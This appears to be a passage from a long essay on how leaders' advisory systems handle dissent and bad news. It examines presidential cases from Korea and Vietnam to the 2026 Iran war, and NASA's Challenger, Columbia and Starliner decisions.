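The Bay of Pigs had at least the last three. The best-known case of advisers who wouldn't raise a hard decision comes from the Korean War. In November 1950, General Douglas MacArthur's forces were advancing through North Korea towards the Chinese border, and Chinese troops had begun to appear. In the political scientist Richard Neustadt's account, President Truman's senior advisers dreaded a Chinese attack and doubted MacArthur's strategy, but each left it to someone else to tell Truman. Late that month the Chinese attacked in force and drove MacArthur's forces back.

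The advisers did keep quiet when they were worried, but later evidence shows that they had largely stopped worrying by the eve of the disaster. George points out that the Chinese broke off contact after early November, and that the advisers' anxiety faded as quiet days passed. By 21 November Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, was fairly optimistic and wanted to let MacArthur try his offensive. Administration witnesses hid this change of mood from Congress in 1951 because revealing it would have damaged the administration.

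The Dominican intervention of 1965 shows the danger of relying on a single channel. Johnson sent troops into the country in April during a revolt, relying heavily on reports from the American embassy. Washington deliberately sought another source only on 29 April, when the intervention was already under way, by sending John Bartlow Martin, a former ambassador. If an embassy and an envoy each misread three crises in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only about one crisis in eleven. The second report adds much less if the envoy talks to the same people as the embassy.

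### George Ball and the domesticated dissenters

George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued the unpopular case against escalating the Vietnam War, but he wasn't the kind of advocate Alexander George had in mind. In October 1964 Ball wrote a long memo opposing escalation and gave it to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and Bundy. It didn't reach Johnson until the following February, after the president had decided on a sustained bombing campaign. Ball kept arguing, and in July 1965 he told Johnson in a White House meeting that the United States could not win. Johnson questioned him at some length and then sent more troops.

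James Thomson, who had worked on Asia at the State Department and the White House, described how this happened in a 1968 article for *The Atlantic*, "How Could Vietnam Happen?". Once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked for his views. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, his colleagues could feel that they had fully heard the case against the war, and the escalation continued. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters and admitted that it had worked on him too, since he had enjoyed being his boss's "favorite dove".

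He also described an "effectiveness trap", in which officials stay quiet on one issue so that powerful people will still listen to them on the next. Stephen Morris's honest social scientist, who withholds bad news to keep the policymaker's trust, is in the same position.

Vice President Hubert Humphrey did not have permission to dissent. After an attack on American forces at Pleiku in February 1965, he tried to prevent the bombing of North Vietnam. According to Townsend Hoopes, a former under secretary of the air force quoted by George, the White House shut Humphrey out for some months, until he decided to "get back on the team".

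Ball's licence to dissent protected him but gave him few of the resources that George thought an advocate needs. He was one official arguing against the secretaries of state and defense and the Joint Chiefs, without a comparable staff to work out how a withdrawal might go. A custodian could have given him that staff and had someone independent test the case for bombing.

Johnson might still have escalated. Thomson claimed that the advisers settled on bombing even though Johnson had asked for all the options, but other sources say Johnson had made clear that he did not intend to lose South Vietnam. Leslie Gelb, who studied the decisions, stressed the belief that losing would have severe political consequences at home. If Johnson understood Ball's case and feared defeat more than a long war, the warning passed all four steps and he made a bad choice. The July meeting fits that reading. But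 the memo's delay and Humphrey's exclusion suggest that Johnson had made up his mind on the bombing before he properly considered the case against it.

### Formal, competitive and collegial White Houses

Pfiffner's *Presidential Decision Making* (2005) describes Richard Tanner Johnson's well-known classification of White Houses. In a formal system, such as Eisenhower's or Nixon's, papers pass up a hierarchy and staff condense them on the way. This saves the president's time, but somebody at each layer may soften a warning. Franklin Roosevelt ran a competitive system, giving rival aides overlapping assignments and hearing from them separately. It was hard to keep information from him, but his aides fought one another a good deal. In Kennedy's collegial system, advisers worked on a problem as a team. They can argue freely in such a system, but it takes up a lot of the president's time, and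 they may slide into agreement if they get on too well.

Presidents rarely stick to one type. Haney (2005) reports in *Foreign-Policy Advising* that they built hybrids to suit their needs in foreign policy crises. Eisenhower's hierarchy, for example, left room for open argument. He said the only way to be sure you had done your best was to bring together the responsible people, with their different viewpoints, and "listen to them debate".

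John Burke, Fred Greenstein and colleagues compared Eisenhower's decision in 1954 not to send ground troops to Vietnam with Johnson's decision to escalate in 1965. Eisenhower brought out conflicting views and considered them explicitly. Johnson tended to narrow the options, and John McCone, the CIA director, recorded that Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". Burke and his colleagues concluded that this dampened discussion without ending all disagreement.

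Two cases can't show whether Eisenhower's system produced the better outcome, because the two presidents also differed in temperament and faced different political climates. Even George, who admired the 1954 debate, thought that none of the participants had an adequate analysis to draw on. The Army's detailed study of what intervention would require seems to have arrived after Eisenhower had decided.

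William Newmann, whose work both Pfiffner and Haney summarise, found that presidents usually begin with a fairly formal advisory process and come to rely on a few trusted people. Presidents are also likely to take more control, and to exclude people, on the policies they care about most, which are often the ones where a missed objection would do the most harm.

### Ford's economic board and Carter's foreign policy

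Gerald Ford came close to multiple advocacy in economic policy. In 1974 he set up an Economic Policy Board and made it the main route by which economic advice reached him. Its executive committee of senior officials met on most working days. The treasury secretary, William Simon, chaired it, but William Seidman, a White House assistant with no department to defend, managed it day to day and acted as honest broker.

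In a 1980 book, Roger Porter, the board's executive secretary, compared multiple advocacy with "adhocracy", in which the president assigns each problem to whoever seems suitable, and with centralized management by White House staff. He thought the board gave Ford a real range of views and made the departments more willing to accept decisions they had argued against, though it took a lot of senior officials' time. Porter had helped run the system he was assessing, so his book is good evidence that multiple advocacy can operate in a real White House but weaker evidence that it led to better policy. He stressed that a good process can't guarantee wise decisions.

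Jimmy Carter's foreign policy was a harder test, because his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had strong views about the Soviet Union. Moens's 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, examines four issues from Carter's first two years, when the administration came close to George's design: a proposal for deep cuts in nuclear weapons, a war in the Horn of Africa, the opening of normal relations with China, and the fall of the Shah of Iran.

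Moens found the basic principles sound but disputed several of George's rules. When Carter's advisers broadly agreed, the system didn't produce a range of options, because nobody wanted to argue for the missing ones. A custodian could then improve the debate by joining in, which George had forbidden. Moens also thought custodians could do some diplomacy and public speaking without much harm. The system broke down when the custodian restricted the flow of information and excluded some advisers.

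This seems the right place to draw the line. If the national security adviser argues for a tougher policy in a meeting, the secretary of state can answer, but he can't answer a memo he never sees. Moens would still generally not let the custodian advise, and wants the president to appoint people who disagree from the start.

Later writers have mostly settled on a similar compromise. Pfiffner lets the honest broker give an opinion as long as it doesn't unfairly undercut other people's, and warns that advisers who distrust the broker will find back channels to the president. Burke, in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, considers running operations the riskiest addition to the job, and thinks a reputation for partisanship does more damage than advocacy. But the job remains awkward even under these looser rules. Daalder and Destler (2019), in *In the Shadow of the Oval Office*, point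 out that national security advisers have to push the government towards decisions while fully and faithfully representing the views of other agencies, including agencies that would rather not decide yet.

### Cost, delay and execution

In a reply to George in the same journal, I. M. Destler (1972) complained in *Multiple Advocacy* that George had defined the custodian's role carefully but paid little attention to where the custodian's power would come from. A custodian with no department, no public voice and no policy to promote has little influence over a determined secretary of defense. George's model was Robert Cutler, the Boston banker who ran Eisenhower's security staff, but Destler thought Cutler had far less influence than George's custodian would need. The custodian could borrow authority from the president, as Cutler did, but that works only as long as the president wants a fair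 debate.

Destler also worried about the burden and delay of staging debates, and about what happens after the decision. Officials don't carry out presidential orders automatically, and Kissinger complained in 1970 of the considerable time he spent making sure that they did. Destler quotes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, who observed that a president who chooses between conflicting advice also chooses between advisers. A cabinet secretary who loses an argument in front of colleagues may also lose standing, and the president may then need that secretary to carry out the winning policy with conviction.

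These drawbacks are real, but avoiding debate has drawbacks too. Some advisers will lose the argument under any system, and if Porter is right, they cooperate more willingly after a fair hearing. The delay can be short, since the ExComm compared two developed plans within a week. George conceded that a crisis leaves less time for debate just when a president most needs it, and he didn't claim to have tested his design beyond decisions about intervention and war.

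Sometimes an issue never reaches the president because raising it would be too politically damaging for any adviser. In the late 1960s only the Army really wanted biological weapons, and within the Army mainly the branch that specialised in them. But neither the secretary of state nor the secretary of defense would risk the political damage of recommending a change. Destler said Nixon's centralized system, in which the White House ordered formal studies from the departments, played an important part in getting the question to Nixon, who then renounced the weapons. This success came from the kind of management George argued against, though he would have recognised the malfunction it corrected. Officials in the same system also learned to present the option they favoured alongside deliberately weak alternatives.

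### Whether one system can suit every president

Paul Kowert argued in *Groupthink or Deadlock* (2002) that presidents learn from their advisers only when the advisory system fits their style. An open president, such as Eisenhower, enjoys conflicting opinions and needs advisers who will supply them. A closed president, such as Ronald Reagan, finds such conflict distressing and does better with an orderly staff that presents agreed recommendations. An open president with a closed system thinks he is hearing every side when he isn't, which Kowert calls groupthink. Quarrelling advisers lead a closed president to deadlock.

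In *Reluctant Customers*, ’t Hart welcomes the idea and agrees that multiple advocacy would have been wrong for Nixon and a formal hierarchy wrong for Bill Clinton. But he finds the evidence unconvincing. Kowert studied only Eisenhower and Reagan, and every case fits his theory perfectly. Kowert also counted a president as having learned when he changed his mind on something he felt strongly about after hearing his staff's arguments, but did not rule out other reasons for the change.

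Mitchell, in *Building Effective Advisory System*, similarly objects that presidents may be unable or unwilling to adapt to a system that doesn't suit how they think. This is a good reason to expect multiple advocacy to fail under some presidents, but a weaker reason to give them the system they prefer, since a president who dislikes disagreement would then get advisers who offer none. A custodian might instead hold the debate without the president and bring him a written account of the two best cases.

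Deadlock is a danger for open presidents as well as closed ones. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne describe groups whose members hold so many different opinions that they can't reach a coherent decision. Three decades after his original proposal, George had come to give equal weight to the dangers of excessive conformity and destructive conflict in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, written with Eric Stern.

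Elizabeth Saunders argues in *No Substitute for Experience* that experienced advisers can't make up for an inexperienced leader, because the leader can't monitor them well. She compares the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, when several of the same people advised George H. W. Bush and then his son, who had much less foreign policy experience. Good Authority's *Sure, Trump's advisers aren't the first to push back against a president* explains that advisers always filter information, but a president who knows the subject may spot a missing fact or a badly thought-out option, as the elder Bush did during the Gulf War. Advisers who expect this have a reason to prepare more carefully.

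Comparing the two wars cannot isolate the effect of the president, because the attacks of September 2001 had also changed a great deal. If Saunders is right, though, a custodian is most valuable to the presidents who are least able to tell whether the custodian is being fair.

### A smaller staff and the Iran war

Donald Trump's second administration has moved away from George's design. Mike Waltz was national security adviser only until 1 May 2025, according to USC Dornsife's *National security advisers manage decision-making as advocates or honest brokers*. Marco Rubio then took the job while remaining secretary of state. Kissinger also held both posts, from 1973 to 1975. Later in May, the White House put more than a hundred National Security Council staff on leave. Rubio said the cuts returned the council to its original purpose and would help it work with the departments.

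A small staff isn't necessarily bad. Burke notes that the council had a staff of 31 in 1949, about half of them on loan from departments. But he also describes that arrangement working poorly, as departments increasingly sent their own drafts straight to the council and clashed there. Combining the two jobs is harder to reconcile with George's rules. The secretary of state is an adviser, a spokesman and an operator, and the other departments would have to trust him to present their case against his own.

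The 2026 war with Iran strained the president's advisers. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, is the president's senior military adviser. In February, before the war, the *Washington Post* reported that he had warned Trump that the United States lacked the munitions and allied support for a long conflict. On 7 August, CNN reported that Caine was privately looking for a way out.

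Most of what CNN reported came from anonymous sources. Ynet's *Trump’s top general seeks Iran war ‘off-ramp’ as US military options narrow* (2026) relays the account of three of them, who said Caine thought that airpower alone was unlikely to achieve Trump's aims and that escalation could backfire. He had reportedly discussed the risks with Rubio, Vice President JD Vance and CIA director John Ratcliffe, and had tried to coordinate positions with senior officials before they met Trump.

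The sources were less clear about what Caine told the president. The Jerusalem Post's *US Gen. Dan Caine looking for alternatives to military escalation in Iran* cites two CNN sources who said he was "doing his job" by delicately raising concerns and offering alternatives at a recent meeting with Trump. One source said he had balanced his criticism by telling Trump that "we could absolutely wreck them" if operations went ahead. O'Neill's (2026) *When Staying in the Room Stops Being Enough*, an opinion column critical of the administration, quotes another source who told CNN that Caine was "pulling punches".

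Much less is on the record. Caine told lawmakers at a public hearing in July that "airpower has its limits". His spokesman, Joseph Holstead, refused to discuss confidential conversations, called the anonymous accounts "agenda-driven" and said they came from people who hadn't been present. A White House official whom Ynet does not name said that Caine always gives Trump accurate, unbiased information and many options, and that Trump then decides. Trump has repeatedly denied that munitions are short.

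If the anonymous accounts are accurate, Caine saw the problem and told several colleagues, and some version of it reached Trump, but Caine may not have conveyed how alarmed he was. The Joint Chiefs did something similar in 1961, when they called poor odds "a fair chance". O'Neill suggests that Caine may have softened his judgement to keep his access to Trump, which would be an example of Thomson's effectiveness trap. O'Neill does not go as far as saying that Caine has failed in his duty. A general who tells a president that a plan is unwise but that the military could still carry it out may be saying exactly what he believes.

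The talks before the meetings can also be read two ways. George warned about advisers who settle their differences out of the president's sight and then present a united front. But officials who each doubt a plan may need to compare notes before any of them will speak up, especially if no custodian ensures their doubts are heard. According to the sources, Caine was trying to make the limits of the military options clear to Trump, so the coordination probably brought more disagreement into the meetings than it kept out.

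In late July, Trump seemed ready to approve a "massive" new round of strikes. One source said only parts of Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, were in favour. Ynet reports that Trump backed away after Middle Eastern allies warned that Iran could retaliate against their energy infrastructure. Caine had also been wary of the strikes, but the reports don't show whether his advice affected Trump's decision.

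## NASA's engineers: Challenger, Columbia and Starliner

Unlike the Joint Chiefs in 1961, the engineers who doubted the space shuttle *Challenger* did not soften their advice. On the evening of 27 January 1986 they told NASA not to launch it the next morning, because the cold might stop the seals in its booster rockets from working. Their own managers reversed the recommendation before midnight. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

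The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, traced the loss to a failed seal in the right-hand booster. It also questioned most of the people who had argued about that seal the night before the launch, so the warning is unusually well documented.

### Cold rubber

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the shuttle's two boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. When the booster ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the first ring into the gap between the metal parts, with the second ring as a backup.

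Tests in 1977 showed that the pressure also bent the metal parts away from each other, widening the gap just as the rings needed to fill it. By December 1982 Marshall had accepted that the second ring might not seal once the gap had widened. It reclassified the joint as a part that had no dependable backup and could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew if it failed.

Cold makes this worse because cold rubber springs back slowly. In early 1985 Thiokol squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of the opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. In a real booster the rings had a fraction of a second to seal. But shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, so the test alone couldn't show where the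 danger began.

### The teleconference

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected the launch site in Florida to stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about eleven hours. Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager in Utah, called several engineers together and found them adamant that this was too cold. He phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, who asked for a presentation from the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund. McDonald wanted the engineers, not the programme managers, to make the decision.

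At about 5.15 p.m. Eastern time, McDonald phoned Marshall's resident manager at the launch site and told him about the engineers' concerns. In a conference call half an hour later, Thiokol suggested delaying the launch until noon or the afternoon. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, took this as a recommendation to delay and advised telling the next level of NASA management. His boss at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, was also on the call but thought Thiokol had only raised some questions for the right people to look into.

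The main teleconference began at 8.45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. The Rogers Commission reconstructed it from their testimony. Thiokol's engineers faxed over their charts, some handwritten. Roger Boisjoly, a member of the company's seal task force, described the launch of January 1985, the coldest so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints and left the grease behind it "jet black" with soot over wide arcs of the ring. Boisjoly said that sealing a joint with colder, harder rubber was like shoving a brick into a crack rather than a sponge. Lund then presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

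Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for a recommendation. Kilminster said he couldn't recommend launching against the engineers' advice. Mulloy then explained why he thought the data did not support that advice. George Hardy, one of Marshall's most senior engineers, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Hardy remembered saying "somewhat appalled", and referring to Thiokol's reading of some of the data. At some point Mulloy also complained that with such a limit NASA might not be able to launch until April, though he believed only the people with him in Florida had heard this.

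Hardy also said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol therefore had a veto, and needed only to repeat its answer.

At about 10.30 Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line. Mulloy and Hardy both recalled that McDonald then urged Kilminster to consider Hardy's point that the second ring would be in position to seal if gas got past the first. Hardy took this as support for launching, but McDonald spent the break arguing with Mulloy for a delay.

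The discussion, planned for five minutes, lasted about thirty. According to Boisjoly, Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol manager in the room, opened by saying a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, went to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again, but stopped when he saw he wasn't getting through. Boisjoly tried showing photographs of the soot, and he stopped too. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching at any point.

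The managers did have a technical argument. They reasoned that if the first O-ring was slow and lost some rubber, it should still seal, and if it didn't, the second ring would. In tests, an O-ring had still sealed with an eighth of an inch cut out of it, more than twice the deepest damage anyone had found in one of these joints.

Around eleven Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald, in Florida, kept objecting after the call and said he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. The NASA managers told him it was not his concern.

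### Who was never told

At about 11.30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston and the next person above Reinartz in the chain of command. They discussed the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in heavy seas, but neither Mulloy nor Reinartz mentioned the O-rings. When a commission member asked Reinartz whether the decision not to take the issue higher was his, he answered, "That is correct, sir."

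At five the next morning, they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and resolved it. Lucas learned that some people at Thiokol had at first opposed launching below 53°F. But he had also seen Kilminster's signed recommendation, and he was not in Aldrich's reporting line, so he told nobody.

Mulloy maintained that he and Reinartz had acted properly. No launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joint, so they had broken no rule and had no waiver to request. In his view, the question concerned one component, and the people responsible for that component had answered it. Donald Kutyna, an air force general on the commission, asked him to imagine a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, and said that he himself would at least have mentioned it to the pilot.

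Aldrich and two other officials involved in approving the launch, Jesse Moore and James Thomas, said that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. Thomas said that he wouldn't have launched if he had known. Lucas was certain that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Thomas and Lucas may have been right about what they would have done, but it would have been very hard to testify otherwise after seven deaths.

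A different warning did reach Aldrich that morning, but in a weaker form than intended. Ice had formed all over the launch tower. Rocco Petrone, who ran the shuttle division at Rockwell, the orbiter's builder, told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the nine o'clock meeting, one of them said Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. A NASA engineering director who was there later said this hadn't sounded like Rockwell's usual way of saying no. The commission found that the ice had not caused the accident and that Rockwell's advice had been ambiguous. It still thought the decision to launch was questionable, because Rockwell had clearly said that the effect of the ice was unknown.

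### Proving that it would fail

Before a launch, contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready. Boisjoly testified that on 27 January the engineers instead had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund noticed the reversal only some days later. He said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and added that the engineers could not prove absolutely that the motor wouldn't work.

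The same evidence can support opposite decisions, depending on what has to be proved. Suppose, as an invented example, that the data suggest a 10 per cent chance of a joint failing. The shuttle stays on the ground if NASA launches only when somebody has shown that the risk is below 1 per cent, but it flies if NASA delays only when somebody has shown that failure is likely. Under the second rule, it can fly even if nobody hides or distorts anything. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that the seals would fail, since five of them did not.

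The engineers' case also had gaps. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He knew only that colder was "away from goodness", and he had been trying since October to get more data on how the rubber behaved.

Someone on the call then pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had also left soot behind the first ring, although its O-rings had been at 75°F. Gas had got past the first ring in these joints on only two flights, the coldest and one of the warmer ones, so temperature did not seem to matter. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left far more soot and that the soot was blacker. He had inspected the hardware himself, but most of the people he had to convince were listening by telephone.

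The figure of 53°F was also open to attack, because it was the temperature of the coldest launch so far and nobody had calculated that the joint became unsafe below it. Thiokol had fired test motors at 49, 45 and 40°F without finding damage, and Mulloy could cite two laboratory tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. These results were less reassuring than they sound, because the test motors lay on their sides, workers had smoothed the putty in the joints before firing, and the tests at 30°F did not use a real joint. But this was difficult to sort out by telephone the night before a launch.

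Thiokol had also spent the previous year advising NASA to keep flying. In February 1985, after the cold flight, it reported that low temperature had made the leak more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but it called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". One of Boisjoly's main charts on 27 January came unchanged from a briefing in Washington the previous August, where Thiokol and Marshall had said it was safe to continue. Mulloy could reasonably ask why Thiokol wanted a new launch rule after 24 flights without one.

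### What the flight record showed

Nobody made a better argument that was available, which was to compare the temperatures of flights with and without O-ring damage. According to the Rogers Commission, the managers looked only at the flights with damage. Seven flights had damage in the joints between segments, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, and the link between cold and damage is hard to see from those temperatures alone. It becomes clear when the undamaged flights are included, because every one of them had taken off at 66°F or above.

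| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage | Share damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 | 15% |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 24. The chance that the coldest flight is one of the seven would be 7/24. Given that, the chance for the next coldest would be 6/23, and then 5/22 and 4/21. Multiplied together:

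7/24 × 6/23 × 5/22 × 4/21 ≈ 1/304

A pattern this strong would occur by chance about 1 time in 300. The commission counted one warm flight as undamaged although its boosters sank. Leaving that flight out changes the figure only to 1 in 253.

A more serious objection is that the leak check, not the cold, may have caused the damage. From early 1984, technicians checked these joints for leaks with air at 200 pounds per square inch instead of 50 or 100. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings, which gave hot gas a path to them, and all four cold flights came after the change. Of the fifteen flights after the change, six had damage. If temperature had no effect, the chance that those six would include the four coldest is 1 in 91, which is still fairly strong evidence that cold played a part.

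The result also depends on which joints are counted. The joint between the nozzle and the rest of the booster had O-rings too, and these were often damaged in warm weather. Including them raises the chance to roughly one in ten, which a sceptic could dismiss. There is good reason to leave them out, since the nozzle joint had a different design and the engineers were worried about the joints between segments. Still, choosing the comparison after seeing the data, as was done here, tends to overstate the evidence.

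These figures don't give the chance of disaster at 31°F, the commission's estimate for *Challenger*'s joints, because that was 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight and a ring can be damaged without the joint failing. But with the full record, the engineers could have answered the point about the warm October flight, which did much to defeat Boisjoly's argument. The commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had ever done such an analysis. The engineers were candid, but they would have been more persuasive if they had also counted the flights on which nothing went wrong.

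### Concealment or habit

According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the commission found that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were dangerous, and had neither told senior officials nor acted quickly enough. The commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer", and that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. On this reading, *Challenger* was lost because a few people gave in to pressure or withheld bad news.

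After years of studying the records and interviewing participants, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that Marshall's managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. She argued that they had followed NASA's procedures and believed the joint was an acceptable risk, because they had come to expect a little more damage after each instance, a process she called the normalization of deviance.

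According to the commission's history of the O-rings, the designers expected no hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, said that leaving the joint unchanged was unacceptable. He later wrote two memos of protest for his boss to sign, and the commission found no reply to either. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring.

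After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and cited a test in which a ring had sealed after losing 0.095. The margin was only about 5 per cent, but NASA now treated the damage as predicted rather than unexpected, and kept flying. In April 1985, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in a nozzle joint, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and the ring never sealed. Mulloy placed a formal constraint on launches, but waived it for every flight that followed. Feynman called the reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA took each safe return as a reason to worry less about the next flight.

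The engineers had adapted too, which Vaughan's account explains better than the commission's. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in a memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and cost lives. Yet he testified that he had still felt comfortable flying in normal temperatures. His colleague Brian Russell wrote in December 1985 to recommend closing the file on O-ring erosion, although nobody had fixed the problem. When the commission asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Ebeling had come to think that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. The commission asked whether he had said so, and he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

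It is less clear that everyone followed the rules. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's level, but Aldrich's office apparently never heard of this one. Aldrich also complained that Marshall and headquarters had discussed the joint in the summer of 1985 without going through him, as the documented reporting channels required. And in February 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the cold had shrunk to one page that didn't mention temperature by the time it reached the top review. Somebody may have wanted to hide the problem, but people also leave out what they consider settled when they summarise, and Marshall considered the problem settled.

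Normalization probably explains why Mulloy and Reinartz thought the dispute too minor to pass on. It doesn't explain Lund, who that same evening had recommended against launching in cold that he did not regard as normal. For his reversal, the better explanation is an important customer's displeasure and the demand for an impossible proof, as the commission thought. (Mason denied that Hardy's remark had much effect on him, and said that such comments bothered engineers more than managers.)

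Some people have also read the launch as groupthink, but that explains only part of it. Mason's remark about hats looks like pressure on a dissenter, and groupthink helps explain the silence when Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, which the people at Marshall took for agreement. But the engineers in Utah had not censored themselves. They had argued for hours and lost, and Boisjoly believed that managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide. Marshall and Thiokol were a customer and a supplier who had been disputing the joint since 1977, rather than a close group. Groupthink on the call also can't explain how they had come to accept burnt O-rings years earlier.

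### Columbia's missing photographs

If the commission was right, NASA could prevent another *Challenger* with better managers and stricter reporting, whereas Vaughan's explanation implies that new managers would gradually come to accept some other fault in much the same way, once it had done no harm often enough. NASA redesigned the joint, changed its management and set up a new safety office, but it lost *Columbia* seventeen years after *Challenger*.

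About 82 seconds after *Columbia*'s launch on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. When the shuttle returned on 1 February, hot gas entered through the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which Vaughan assisted, found that foam had come off on most flights for which NASA had pictures. The design rules did not allow debris to strike the shuttle, but managers had come to regard foam damage as something to repair between flights.

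Engineers saw the strike on film the day after launch. No camera had a clear view of the wing, so they tried to get the Defense Department to photograph it in orbit. The board counted three separate attempts. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked around to find out who required the pictures. When nobody would claim the requirement, she ended the effort. The engineers then needed to show that the pictures were essential. That depended on how bad the damage was, which they had wanted the pictures to show.

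*Columbia*'s engineers were in a harsher position than Boisjoly had been. He lacked data that nobody had yet produced, while they knew how to get the data they needed but could not get permission. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible. He showed it to a colleague but never sent it.

Ham's team met only five times during the 16-day flight. On 24 January a manager summarised the engineers' analysis for the team and reported no threat to the crew's safety. The summary left out most of the uncertainty, including the fact that the engineers had used a computer model for a piece of foam far larger than any it had been designed for. Ham had remarked at an earlier meeting that there wasn't much anyone could do about damage, a belief that would give managers little reason to look for it. The board later concluded that sending up another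 shuttle to rescue the crew would have been difficult but possible.

Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, recalls studying the *Columbia* accident with two colleagues and finding that organizations actively play down ambiguous threats. *Columbia* fits that description better than *Challenger*. The engineers in 1986 gave NASA a definite recommendation with a number in it, while those in 2003 had a worry and a request, which a busy manager could turn down without feeling that she had overruled anyone's advice.

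### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station on a test flight planned for eight to fourteen days. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a while the capsule could not move forward. Starliner docked after four of them recovered. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether Wilmore and Williams should come home in it.

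NASA finally sent the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts returned the following March in a SpaceX Dragon capsule. This time, the people who objected got much of what they wanted, but they got it late, after the flight had gone ahead with a known fault. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes how thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier uncrewed flights, and NASA had accepted the risk of more failures without solving the overheating problem behind them. Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, said that the investigations of those flights had often stopped before finding the cause. This seems much like how NASA handled the O-ring problems before the Challenger accident.

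In February 2026 NASA published a 312-page report on the flight, based on an investigation that included interviews with 66 people. Roberto quotes its main findings on dissent. Throughout the mission, the leaders of NASA's Commercial Crew Program and of Boeing's team conveyed that they accepted the risk and were ready to bring the crew back in Starliner. Many of their colleagues thought this was premature. The investigators wrote that the impression that the programme's leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone "created organizational silence". One person recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." In laboratory experiments, groups also discussed less when a leader announced a preference early.

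Interviewees described yelling in the meetings, and one called it probably the ugliest environment they had ever been in. Witnesses also described people berating safety engineers while their microphones were muted, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. The managers published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Staff from outside Boeing and the Commercial Crew Program felt particularly excluded, Scientific American reports, and some thought the astronauts' safety should have been more central. The investigators, however, found that crew safety had been the main subject of discussion throughout.

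Several interviewees felt that strong personalities in the programme and at Boeing were lobbying for Starliner rather than analysing it. The programme had a reason to want Starliner to succeed, because NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts and by 2024 only SpaceX was doing so. Isaacman said that many witnesses believed the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. NASA admitted that it had let the goal of having two providers influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission. The programme's managers were therefore advocates who also, in effect, ran the debate, a combination that Alexander George warned presidents against.

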